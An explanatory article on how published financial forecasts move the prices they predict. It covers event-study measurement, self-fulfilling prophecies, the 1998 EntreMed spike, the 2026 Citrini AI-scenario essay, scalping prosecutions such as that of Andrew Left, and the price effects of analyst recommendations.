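# Authoritative financial forecasts that move the prices they forecast

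## How a forecast can move a price, and how the effect is measured

A financial forecast is a judgement about what an asset such as a share, bond or currency will be worth, or about how likely a borrower is to repay. Stock analysts, credit rating agencies, newspaper columnists and central banks publish forecasts every day, and investors now also ask AI chatbots for them. Some forecasts change the prices they describe, often within minutes, because traders set prices by acting on what they expect. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not influence its orbit, as the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

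Economists call the price change caused by publishing a forecast its price impact. Sociologists of finance call a forecast or model performative if it changes what it describes. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a forecast caused a price move. If an analyst predicts that a share will rise and it does, the analyst may have known something about the company, or the prediction may simply have brought in buyers. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to know by what mechanism the price moved, whether the forecast contained real information, and whether the move lasted.

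### Four routes from forecast to price

A forecast can move a price by revealing information, by drawing attention to an asset or coordinating the people who trade it, by triggering a rule or contract, or by becoming the tool traders use to calculate prices.

Standard economics expects a forecast to move a price by conveying information. If an analyst visits shops and reports that a retailer's sales have collapsed, traders lower their estimate of its profits and the share price falls to match. Competition makes the adjustment fast. According to *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026), if a public forecast implied a profit beyond the normal reward for bearing risk, traders would enlarge their bets until the profit vanished. A credible forecast that a share now at 50 will be at 55 next month therefore tends to lift it towards 55 today, and readers who buy afterwards gain little.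 The economist John Muth (1961) went further in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, concluding that if businesses already expect roughly what the best economic theory predicts, a public prediction has no substantial effect unless it rests on inside information.

Forecasts with familiar content still sometimes move prices. On 1 November 2007 Meredith Whitney, an analyst at CIBC World Markets, downgraded the bank Citigroup. Its shares fell by more than 6%, and its chief executive left two days later. Loh and Stulz (2009) note in *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?* that other analysts had downgraded Citigroup in the preceding weeks in reports with similar content. One explanation is that a trader who has already read the argument may still sell on hearing it from a famous source, because other traders will hear it too and may sell first. *Price as Focal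 Point* (2026), a paper on election prediction markets, argues that a public forecast coordinates behaviour once it becomes common knowledge, meaning that people know it and know that others know it. This happens most readily when there is no rival signal, such as a poll or an expert consensus.

A forecast can move a price through rules and contracts, without persuading anyone. An investment fund's rules may forbid it to hold bonds below a certain credit rating. When an agency downgrades a bond below that rating, the fund has to sell it, even if its managers think the agency is mistaken. A large forced reaction of this kind is called a cliff effect.

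Traders may also quote a model's output as their price. The usual example is the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo with the canonical demonstration that the formula shaped traders' behaviour in ways that made it true. MacKenzie separated three degrees of the effect: people may merely use a model, their use of it may change what they do, or their use of it may make the market more like the model. He named the third degree Barnesian performativity. Only this degree makes the model more accurate, and evidence that traders carried the formula around with them does not establish it.

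One publication can move a price in several of these ways at once. A downgrade may contain news, make headlines and trigger a fund's selling rule on the same morning, but the price chart will show only a single fall.

### Measuring the move

Economists measure price impact with an event study: they compare how a price moved around a dated announcement with how it would normally have moved. Perhaps the first published example dates from 1933, when James Dolley looked at 95 stock splits and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. Dolley used raw price changes, so a generally rising market could have produced some of the result. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the method that has been standard since the late 1960s, which removes the market's share of the movement. The researcher first estimates, over a period before the event (120 trading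 days, say), how the share usually responds to the market:

normal return = α + β × market return

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this normal return. The estimation period excludes the event so that the event doesn't distort the estimate of the normal return.

For example, a share with a market sensitivity of 1.2 and no drift might rise 3.0% on the day a newspaper recommends it, while the market rises 0.5%. The market accounts for 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6% of the rise, leaving an abnormal return of 2.4%. Whether that is large depends on the share's noise, which is the standard deviation of its abnormal returns on ordinary days. If the noise is 2%, the move is 1.2 standard deviations, and under a bell curve a move at least that large, up or down, happens on about 23% of days. If the noise is 1%, the move is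 2.4 standard deviations and happens on fewer than 2% of days. The move is therefore unremarkable if the noise is 2% but probably remarkable if it is 1%, although real share prices have extreme days more often than a bell curve predicts.

A single event is therefore weak evidence, so most event studies average over many. If the events are independent, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so averaging 100 events reduces noise of 2% to 0.2%. MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from 1989 to 1993. An announcement counted as good news if earnings beat the analysts' average forecast by more than 2.5%, and as bad news if they fell short by more than that. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97% for good-news shares and −0.68% for bad-news shares, each many times its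 margin of error. The running totals, counted from 20 trading days before the announcement, were as follows.

| Announcement | Day before | Day after | 20 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news (189) | +1.00% | +2.22% | +2.38% |
| As expected (173) | +0.24% | +0.14% | −0.05% |
| Bad news (238) | −0.86% | −1.74% | −1.26% |

An earnings report is a fact rather than a forecast, so these figures are a useful benchmark for how prices move in response to genuine news.

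An average effect can be real even when most individual effects are too small to detect. Loh and Stulz compared the price reaction to each change in an analyst's recommendation with the share's usual price fluctuations, after removing days with other company news. Only about 10% of the changes produced a reaction that was statistically significant at the 5% level, and in more than a third of cases the price moved in the opposite direction to the change. The typical downgrade came with an abnormal return of roughly −1%, which an investor following one company could not have distinguished from an ordinary daily fall.

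### Lasting moves and reversals

How the price behaves after an announcement gives a clue to why it moved. When news changes what a company is worth, traders have no reason to restore the old price. When a rush of buying comes without news, buyers have to offer more to persuade existing holders to sell, and the price ends up above what the company's prospects justify. Holders who notice this sell, and the price drifts back. Economists call the temporary change price pressure and the drift back a reversal. In MacKinlay's sample, the good-news shares kept their gains for the full 20 days, while the bad-news shares recovered by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

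The test works best over short periods. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, call short-horizon methods quite reliable but see serious limitations in long-horizon ones. Noise grows with the square root of time, so a share with 1% of noise a day has about 4.5% over 20 trading days and about 16% over a year. If the newspaper's recommendation lifted that share by 2.4%, nobody could tell from its price alone a month later whether the gain had lasted. Averaging over 100 similar recommendations reduces the noise to about 0.45% over 20 days, which would make a full reversal easy to see, but the noise over a year is still 1.6%. Errors in estimating the normal return accumulate faster than noise. An error of 0.02% a day is negligible in a two-day window but adds up to 5% over 250 days.

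Other news on the same day is a more common source of error. Analysts often write when something has just happened to the company. Loh and Stulz cite findings that 12 to 13% of recommendations fall in the three days around a quarterly earnings announcement, where an even spread would put 4.8%. An analyst who downgrades a share on the morning after terrible results will seem to have caused a fall that was really due to the results. Averaging over thousands of cases does not remove this bias, because the timing of recommendations depends on the news. Researchers therefore drop the contaminated days. The problem also affects studies that compare how different companies responded to a single event. Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024) found that other events at the same time could produce false positives in nearly half of such tests, when the significance level should have limited them to 1%.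 Noise also tends to rise around events, and Kothari and Warner warn that judging a move against the noise of quiet months will overstate its significance. If the noise of the share in the example doubled from 1% to 2% on the day of the recommendation, its 2.4% move would be unremarkable.

When traders anticipate an event, its measured effect is too small, because an abnormal return captures only what they had not foreseen. Suppose a share is worth 100 if a rating agency leaves the company's rating unchanged and 92 if it downgrades the company, and traders put the chance of a downgrade at 75%. The share already trades at 94, so it falls by only 2 when the downgrade comes, although the downgrade lowers the share's value by 8. Similarly, in the earnings figures, nearly half of the good-news shares' eventual gain had arrived by the day before the announcement. *Event study methods in corporate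 governance studies* (2023) therefore advises researchers to date an event from the day the market first learns of it, which for a leaked report may be well before publication.

Another weakness of the reversal test is that it assumes a forecast without information leaves the underlying value unchanged. If the forecast changes that value, the price move can last even though the forecast had no basis.

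### Merton's bank

Merton's 1948 essay gives the classic example, which is invented. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. If the bank had had listed shares, an event study would have found a large negative abnormal return on the day of the rumour and no reversal afterwards. A researcher relying on that test would have wrongly concluded that the rumour was well informed.

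Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false idea come true. The initial falsehood matters because Merton was mainly concerned with racial prejudice, in which people cite the results of discrimination to justify it. Merton observed that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. In finance, it is more useful to apply the term loosely to any forecast that helps cause the outcome it predicts, whether or not it had some basis to begin with. Merton tells readers of the parable that the bank was sound, but whether a real bank or an indebted government would have survived without the forecast is usually in dispute.

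*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and MacKenzie's Barnesian performativity among the rediscoveries of Merton's concept. The investor George Soros built a theory of markets on a related notion, reflexivity. Merton also mentioned the opposite case in a footnote, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. Muth's model of a farm market shows how this can happen with prices. Farmers who expect a high price at harvest plant more, and the larger crop lowers the price.

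### Forecasts that survive their own publication

If publishing a forecast can push the outcome towards it or away from it, a public forecast may be correct only by luck. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing on election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), writing on a commodity market in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied in separate papers that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. Palacio-Vera (2023) summarises the argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the price that results once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, and a value of P that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point.

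Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, used a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to prove that a fixed point exists if the reaction is bounded and continuous, that is, if the price stays within some range and a small change in the forecast never makes it jump. For example, if a single price must lie between 0 and 200, the price minus the forecast is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 200. This difference changes without jumping as the forecast rises from 0 to 200, so it must equal zero for at least one forecast in that range.

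Suppose the price settles at 80 plus 0.2 times the published forecast. A forecast of 120 produces a price of 104, which is 16 below the forecast. A forecast of 50 produces a price of 90. Only a forecast of 100 comes true, because 80 + 0.2 × 100 = 100. A forecaster who did not know the rule could still find this number by publishing each resulting price as the next forecast. Publishing 120 produces 104, publishing 104 produces 100.8, and so on toward 100.

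Other reactions have the same fixed point but behave differently. In the table, each forecaster first forecasts 120, then twice publishes the last observed price as the new forecast.

| Price, if F is the forecast | Prices that follow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80 + 0.2F | 104, 100.8, 100.2 | settles quickly at 100 |
| 10 + 0.9F | 118, 116.2, 114.6 | creeps towards 100 |
| 1.5F − 50 | 130, 145, 167.5 | runs away from 100 |
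| 120 − 0.2F | 96, 100.8, 99.8 | settles at 100 from alternate sides |
| 250 − 1.5F | 70, 145, 32.5 | swings ever more widely |

The second row shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of a forecaster's skill. When the price follows the forecast nine-tenths of the way, a forecast that is 20 above the fixed point misses by only 2. If the price followed the forecast all the way, every forecast would come true. When the reaction is negative, the same error of 20 produces a larger miss, 24 in the fourth row and 50 in the last. In the third and fifth rows a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster who keeps correcting the previous error will never reach it.

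The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses how much the forecaster has to know, including how far people will believe the forecast. If fewer traders than expected act on it, so that the 0.2 in the first rule becomes 0.1, the forecast that comes true drops from 100 to about 89. The conditions of the proof can also fail. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The simplest way for a correct forecast not to exist is for the outcome to jump when the forecast crosses some threshold. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with an epidemic.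 A forecast of many infections leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few leads to no distancing and many infections. The financial equivalent would be an authority that supports a price whenever the published forecast is below 100. If the price rises to 110 with support and sinks to 90 without it, no single forecast can be right.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who repeatedly publishes forecasts and learns from the outcomes can efficiently arrive at forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when outcomes react to forecasts in jumps. The forecaster may have to randomise, and the resulting forecasts can be of very little use. In the example of the price support, one could publish 99.9 half the time and 100.1 the other half. The price would be 110 half the time and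 90 the other half, so forecasts and prices would both average 100, but every forecast would miss by about 10. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass demanding tests of whether they match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes.

A reaction may also have more than one fixed point. Merton's Last National Bank has two, because it survives if everyone expects it to survive and fails if everyone expects it to fail. Palacio-Vera traces this to people who do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. Where such people predominate and believe the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even though the forecaster could not have made a correct private one. A forecaster could have publicly predicted either the bank's failure or its survival and been right without looking at its books. An ordinary scoring rule, which compares a forecast with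 the outcome, would have given the forecast a perfect score in either case.

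## Publicity without news: EntreMed in 1998 and the Citrini report in 2026

When a forecast contains new information, its release gives traders the news and the publicity at once, and the price change combines the effects of both. For EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company, most of the publicity came more than five months after the news.

### EntreMed

EntreMed, founded in 1991, had sales of $4.8 million and had never made a profit. It was developing two drugs, angiostatin and endostatin, which came from Judah Folkman's laboratory at Children's Hospital in Boston. The drugs cut off the blood supply that tumours need to grow, and in mice they made large tumours shrink and disappear. *Nature* published results on endostatin in November 1997, and several newspapers, including the *New York Times*, covered the research at the time. The shares rose 28% to $15.25 on the day of the *Nature*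 paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. By Friday 1 May 1998 they had fallen to $12.063, about their price before the paper.

On Sunday 3 May the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about the same drugs. EntreMed's shares opened on Monday at $85, seven times Friday's price, and closed at $51.81. Its chief financial officer, Nelson Campbell, said the article had made more people aware of the research and that new scientific findings had nothing to do with the jump. CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998) put the day's gain in market value at $509 million, which implies about 12.8 million shares. With that many shares, the jump after the *Nature* paper had added about $43 million, roughly a twelfth as much.

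Part of the rise was gone by Monday's close, when the shares were 39% below their opening price. But they closed above $30 in the three following weeks, which was still two and a half times the price on the Friday before the article. The buying also spread to other biotechnology shares. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a large drug company that had licensed angiostatin in 1995, rose by about 3%.

The lasting part of the rise is harder to explain than the spike. If EntreMed's price had already reflected all published information, an article about five-month-old findings should not have moved it. Perhaps the phrase "cure for cancer" excited buyers into paying too much. Or perhaps $12 had been too low, because few investors had read *Nature* or understood what the paper meant for the company. Either way, EntreMed's price was wrong for weeks or months.

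EntreMed's fair value is hard to settle because the company was a long shot. Suppose that a working cancer drug would have made it worth $10 billion and that failure would have made it worth nothing. At $12 a share, the company was worth about $154 million, which implies a 1.5% chance of success. A price of $30 implies a 3.8% chance, and Monday's close implies 6.6%. Nobody could have said with confidence from mouse data which of these figures was right. Jim Pluda, an oncologist at the National Cancer Institute, told CNNfn that many compounds had cured mice and then failed in people. The stock analyst Kurt Funderburg thought $52 "a bit overdone" for a treatment that nobody had tested on humans, and expected no product before 2001.

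The article may also have shown investors how excited experts were about the research, which the *Nature* paper had not. Most investors could not judge the biology themselves, but they could draw conclusions from that excitement. The Nobel laureate James Watson called the work the most promising thing he had seen in his lifetime. The late-reading explanation is weaker for the rest of the biotechnology sector, because companies with no claim on either drug had little to gain from Folkman's results in mice.

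The publicity could even have raised the value of the company. EntreMed had no profits and depended on money from investors and partners. It could now raise two and a half times as much cash for each new share it sold, and it was in talks with large drug companies over endostatin. If the attention helped it get better terms, some of the rise in its share price would have been justified even though the article contained no new science.

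In November 1998 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce Folkman's results. EntreMed's shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day and ended at about $25, still twice their price before the Sunday front-page article. Traders evidently responded to scientific news when they got it, but that article had set the price from which the shares fell.

### Tips in a newspaper column and on television

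EntreMed is a single, extraordinary case. Researchers who study regular columns and programmes that recommend shares can average over many similar events, and the price effects they find are smaller and fade sooner.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s Dartboard column ran a monthly contest between investment professionals, who each picked a share, and darts thrown at the stock listings. In *The "Dartboard" Column*, Brad Barber and Douglas Loeffler (1993) found that after publication the professionals' picks had an average abnormal return of about 4% over two days, on roughly twice the normal trading volume. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days.

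The stocks chosen by dart served as a control group. They appeared in the same column on the same day as the professionals' picks but had no comparable jump, so readers were responding to the professionals' endorsement and not just to a mention in the newspaper. This does not establish that the endorsement had any value. Because the rise partly reversed, Barber and Loeffler concluded that some of it was price pressure from naive buyers and some reflected information in the recommendations.

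In *Market Madness?* (2012), Joseph Engelberg, Caroline Sasseville and Jared Williams studied *Mad Money*, an American television programme on which the former hedge-fund manager Jim Cramer recommends shares. The programme airs in the evening, after the stock exchanges have closed, so they could compare the last price before a recommendation with the first price the next morning, leaving little time for other news to affect the price. Buy recommendations raised prices overnight by an average of a little over 2%, and the gain reversed over the next few months. Both the jump and the reversal were largest for small, thinly traded shares, which professional traders find expensive to bet against.

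Engelberg and colleagues also used daily audience figures and found that the overnight jump was larger when more high-income viewers were watching. The quality of Cramer's analysis alone can't easily explain this, because the analysis is the same whoever watches. Sell recommendations had only weak effects, which fits an explanation based on small investors' attention, since any viewer can buy a share but few already own the one Cramer tells them to sell.

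Cramer's buy recommendations looked skilful when checked against the next morning's opening price, but most of the evidence of skill was gone within a few months. EntreMed was the sort of small company whose price should have fallen back in the same way, yet much of its gain persisted. One possible reason is that professionals can compare an overpriced retailer's share price with its profits and bet against it, whereas EntreMed had no profits.

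### The Citrini report

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm that publishes investment analysis on the newsletter platform Substack, released *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written with Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic collapse. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and it attaches no probability to any of the events. Readers had some reason to take it seriously, because the firm, which James van Geelen founded in 2023, had become the top finance publication on Substack after identifying good investments in AI and weight-loss drugs early on.

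The collapse begins when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, become good enough to replace office workers. Companies dismiss staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers spend less, so other companies lose revenue and dismiss staff too. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

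Citrini also described how particular businesses would fail. In the scenario, coding agents make it cheap to launch rivals to the delivery company DoorDash, and shopping agents check every rival for the lowest fee instead of opening the app on a customer's home screen. Agents also avoid the 2 to 3% fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. American Express suffers most among the card companies, because it loses its fees and its white-collar customers.

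Readers had less than a day to share the essay before the stock exchanges opened on Monday. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* recounts that Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, drew further attention to the essay on social media.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones index by 1.7%, or 822 points, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Shares in several of the companies in the essay fell much further. A scornful blog post, Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence, erratic trade policy* (2026), includes CNN's figures for American Express, DoorDash and the private equity firm KKR. A reader commenting on a forum post that shares the essay's title, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, gave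 the figure for Mastercard and put the S&P 500's fall at 1.04%.

| Company | Change on 23 February 2026 | Change beyond the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| KKR | −8.89% | −7.85 points |
| American Express | −7.20% | −6.16 points |
| DoorDash | −6.60% | −5.56 points |
| Mastercard | −5.77% | −4.73 points |

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the essay. The last column is a crude substitute that assumes each share normally moves one for one with the index. The assumption matters little here. Even if American Express usually moved twice as much as the market, the market would account for only about 2 percentage points of its 7.2% fall. Subtracting the index could also understate the effect, because the essay may have helped pull the index down.

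Ordinary noise is a bigger concern. *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (Rennison, 2026) cites analysts at Barclays who found that individual shares had recently moved almost seven times as much as the S&P 500, on average. For weeks, investors had been selling shares in companies that looked vulnerable to AI. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) described such selling on 13 February, nine days before the essay appeared. Shares in the kind of companies Citrini wrote about were therefore already falling on some days, so a 6% fall was less remarkable than it would have been in a calm month.

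Traders could have caused a fall of this size while still thinking the scenario unlikely. If the scenario would leave DoorDash worth 80% less than they had thought, an abnormal fall of 5.56% corresponds to a rise of about 7 percentage points in the probability they gave it. That is still a large revision for an essay with no new facts about DoorDash.

### Other news on the same Monday

The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, and Trump had responded with new ones under a different law. The European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States, and there were reports that Trump might attack Iran. Such news affects the whole market, so subtracting the index should remove much of its effect from the figure for DoorDash, which mostly delivers local meals. The subtraction works less well for American Express, because fear of a weaker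 economy, whether it comes from tariffs or from an essay, tends to hurt consumer lenders more than the average company.

IBM had the most striking fall of the day, 13.2%, its worst since 2000. Entrepreneur's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* listed it in the same passage as companies that Citrini had named. But that Monday the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude model could help programmers work with COBOL, an old programming language that much of the banking system still runs on. IBM sells large computers and services for COBOL systems. City AM reported that its shares fell after the announcement, and shares in companies that modernise old software fell as well. IBM's loss is therefore poor evidence that the essay moved prices. The essay may have made investors more nervous about Anthropic's announcement, but daily prices are not enough to separate the two influences.

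Minute-by-minute prices could better separate the essay's effect from that of Anthropic's announcement. The essay was available before trading opened, so its effect should have begun with the first trades, while any reaction to Anthropic should have begun with the announcement. A researcher could also compare the companies Citrini named with close rivals it left out, but few such rivals remain among card companies because the essay names Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Synchrony, Capital One and Discover.

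On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, leaving it about a quarter of a percent below Friday's close. Rennison gives two-day figures for two of the companies that had fallen hardest. Expedia, a travel-booking company of the kind that fails early in Citrini's scenario, lost 7% on Monday and gained 5% on Tuesday, recovering about two-thirds of its loss. IBM gained 3% on Tuesday, recovering about a fifth of its loss. We would expect this pattern if Expedia's fall was mainly price pressure and IBM's was mainly a response to news. But two companies over two days are weak evidence, and the whole market was rising on Tuesday.

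### Did the essay contain information?

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, which led some listeners to believe that Martians had landed. He thought the essay might have played a part in Monday's fall even though it "brought no new facts to the table", because tariffs and the threat of war had already put investors on edge. Krugman argued that if AI makes businesses much more productive, prices fall and people who keep their jobs can afford to buy more. Total spending would drop only if the losers from AI were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he saw no evidence of that.

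Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a longer rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power than companies were then using, and the extra demand would raise its price. Employers would keep workers for any task where computing cost more than they did. Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* broadly sided with Citadel but allowed that wages could stagnate for decades while output grew, as happened in Britain during the early industrial revolution.

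These replies bear more on the S&P 500 than on DoorDash. Krugman and Flight mainly disputed the claim that AI would cause a general slump. DoorDash's value depends on whether agents will send its customers elsewhere, which could happen even in a booming economy. Krugman conceded that AI might well disrupt many businesses but said this was "hardly news". If so, share prices should already have reflected it. The same objection applied to EntreMed. It has the same weakness in both cases, because a published argument affects prices only to the extent that investors have read it and thought it through. Citrini may have led some investors to consider for the first time how a card company earns its fees. Others may have sold simply because they expected other investors to sell.

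The essay also describes how falling share prices could help bring about its scenario. In Citrini's story, when a company's shares have dropped by 40 to 60%, its board demands action and its managers cut staff and buy AI, which speeds up the collapse. If companies do behave this way, a report that lowers their share prices makes its own scenario slightly more likely. The falls of 23 February were far smaller than those in the story, and the index had recovered most of its loss a day later, so any effect of this kind was probably negligible.

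### Trading ahead of one's own recommendation

A person who can move a price by publishing an opinion can make money without being right about the company. They can buy the stock, publish a favorable opinion, and then sell to their readers, a practice lawyers call scalping.

The leading American case is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963. Capital Gains sold an investment newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments. Each time, the price and trading volume rose within a few days, and the firm sold at a profit without telling its subscribers about its trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, sued to make the firm disclose such trades.

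The Court agreed that the concealment was a fraud on the firm's clients under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC did not have to prove that the firm meant to harm subscribers or that any of them had lost money. It also did not matter whether the shares were good investments. The Court was concerned with the adviser's motive, because someone who trades on the effect of a recommendation may choose a share because readers will push up its price, not because it is worth owning. Subscribers who know about the trades can judge whether the advice is disinterested. The Court therefore required disclosure but did not forbid advisers to own what they recommend.

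In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does not cover publishers of genuine, impersonal newsletters for the general public. The government usually has to prosecute people who comment publicly on shares under the general law against securities fraud. It used that law against Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research and was best known as a short seller. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. On 1 June 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Left of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four counts. Prosecutors put the profits at at least $21 million.

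One of the trades, in the chipmaker Nvidia, shows how the method worked, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. In November 2018 Left wrote to a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and asked for an argument that Nvidia's shares had fallen too far, drawn from the best ideas in other analysts' notes. Later that morning he took positions that would gain if the shares rose, including options that expired three days later. He then announced on Twitter, with the shares at about $143.64, that Citron was buying Nvidia and expected to see $165 before $120. Less than two hours later he had sold everything he had bought before the tweet, with the shares at $150 to $151, for a profit of at least $960,000. Nvidia reached $154 that day and was back at $144 the next.

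Left's public target implied a 15% gain, but he sold after a gain of about 5%. The price path looks like price pressure followed by an almost complete reversal, although the figures aren't adjusted for the market's movement. Left said the argument came from notes that analysts had already written, so the tweet added little besides Citron's name.

The prosecution did not depend on Left's reports being false. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) notes that regulators later pursued some of the companies Left had criticised. It describes the case as the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller based on trading rather than the content of the research. The government argued that Left told half-truths because he chose to tell readers his position and target price but not that he was about to sell. Prosecutors also showed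 that he had placed orders in advance to close positions at prices far from his published targets, and accused him of hiding his links with hedge funds.

Left's lawyers replied that he had made no false statements and that forcing a commentator to reveal trading plans violates the constitutional right to free speech. They added that readers had not been defrauded of property, because everyone who traded got the shares or money they had bargained for. The court rejected these arguments before trial. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, has attacked the judge's instruction to the jury about half-truths. He argues that the instruction stretches a duty that applies to companies selling shares to the public, and that Citron owed its followers no such duty.

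The verdict was not yet final in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026) reported that Left's lawyers had asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated form and also found him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial. As of 25 August, Left was due to be sentenced on 31 August and intended to appeal afterwards, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

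Critics of the verdict worry that it may discourage honest research. A short seller who uncovers a fraud also expects the price to fall on publication and has to close the position at some point. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg for *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that the case would frighten short sellers into silence. If that happens, prices will reflect less bad news.

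Left had warned readers that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that he knew he would trade and should have said so. Other firms have changed their wording since his indictment in 2024. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication, and has now added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital went further and told readers to assume that it had sold short heavily just before publishing and would buy the shares back just afterwards. Such warnings address the complaint about concealment, but the publisher can still profit from the price impact if enough readers trade on the report despite the warning.

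## Analyst upgrades and downgrades

Brokerage firms employ analysts to follow particular companies, forecast their earnings and advise clients whether to buy or sell their shares. Analysts usually summarize their advice in a recommendation on a five-point scale from strong buy to sell, although many brokers switched to a three-point scale of buy, hold and sell in 2002. Databases hold well over a hundred thousand of these recommendations, so researchers can study their effect on prices far more systematically than the effect of a newspaper article or a short seller's tweet.

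Analysts rarely tell clients to sell. Of the 154,134 recommendations that Loh and Stulz collected for 1994 to 2006, just over half were buy or strong buy, and only 7% were in the two lowest grades. A buy rating therefore gives investors little new information, and most studies look at changes in an analyst's rating. Even then, the most common downgrade, from buy to hold, is not a recommendation to sell.

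A broker's clients see its recommendations first, so a client who buys before the public hears of an upgrade can profit from its price impact alone. The court opinion in *Barclays Capital Inc v. Theflyonthewall.Com* lists these clients as hedge funds, private equity firms, money managers, mutual funds, pension funds and wealthy individuals. Brokers earn much of their revenue from commissions on these clients' trades, so a recommendation that makes clients trade brings in money whether or not it is right. In 2006 several large brokers sued Theflyonthewall.com, a subscription news site, for passing their recommendations to non-clients, but they lost on appeal in 2011. According to Foley & Lardner's *Second Circuit Reverses Injunction Against Dissemination of Time-Sensitive Financial Information* (2011), brokers issue most recommendations between midnight and 7 a.m., before American exchanges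 open, and the appeal judges remarked that recommendations tend to be self-fulfilling whatever the quality of the report.

### Immediate moves and later drift

*Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?* (Womack, 1996) examined new buy and sell recommendations from major American brokers. Prices moved sharply at once, although few of the recommendations coincided with public news or contained previously unavailable facts. Prices then drifted further in the same direction. Shares with new buy recommendations gained another 2.4% on average before the drift stopped, while shares with new sell recommendations lost another 9.1% over six months.

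The shares that Jim Cramer recommended on *Mad Money* lost their gains over a similar period. If price pressure alone had caused the initial fall after an analyst's sell recommendation, that fall should have reversed too. Instead, the shares kept falling, which suggests that analysts had identified overpriced companies and that investors were slow to act on the advice.

That reading has two weaknesses. Shares that have been falling tend to go on falling for some months, a pattern economists call momentum. If analysts tend to turn against shares that are already falling, some of the 9.1% would have happened without their recommendations. A recommendation may also go on influencing people after the first day, as other analysts follow it and more investors hear about it, and this would produce the same drift as information spreading slowly.

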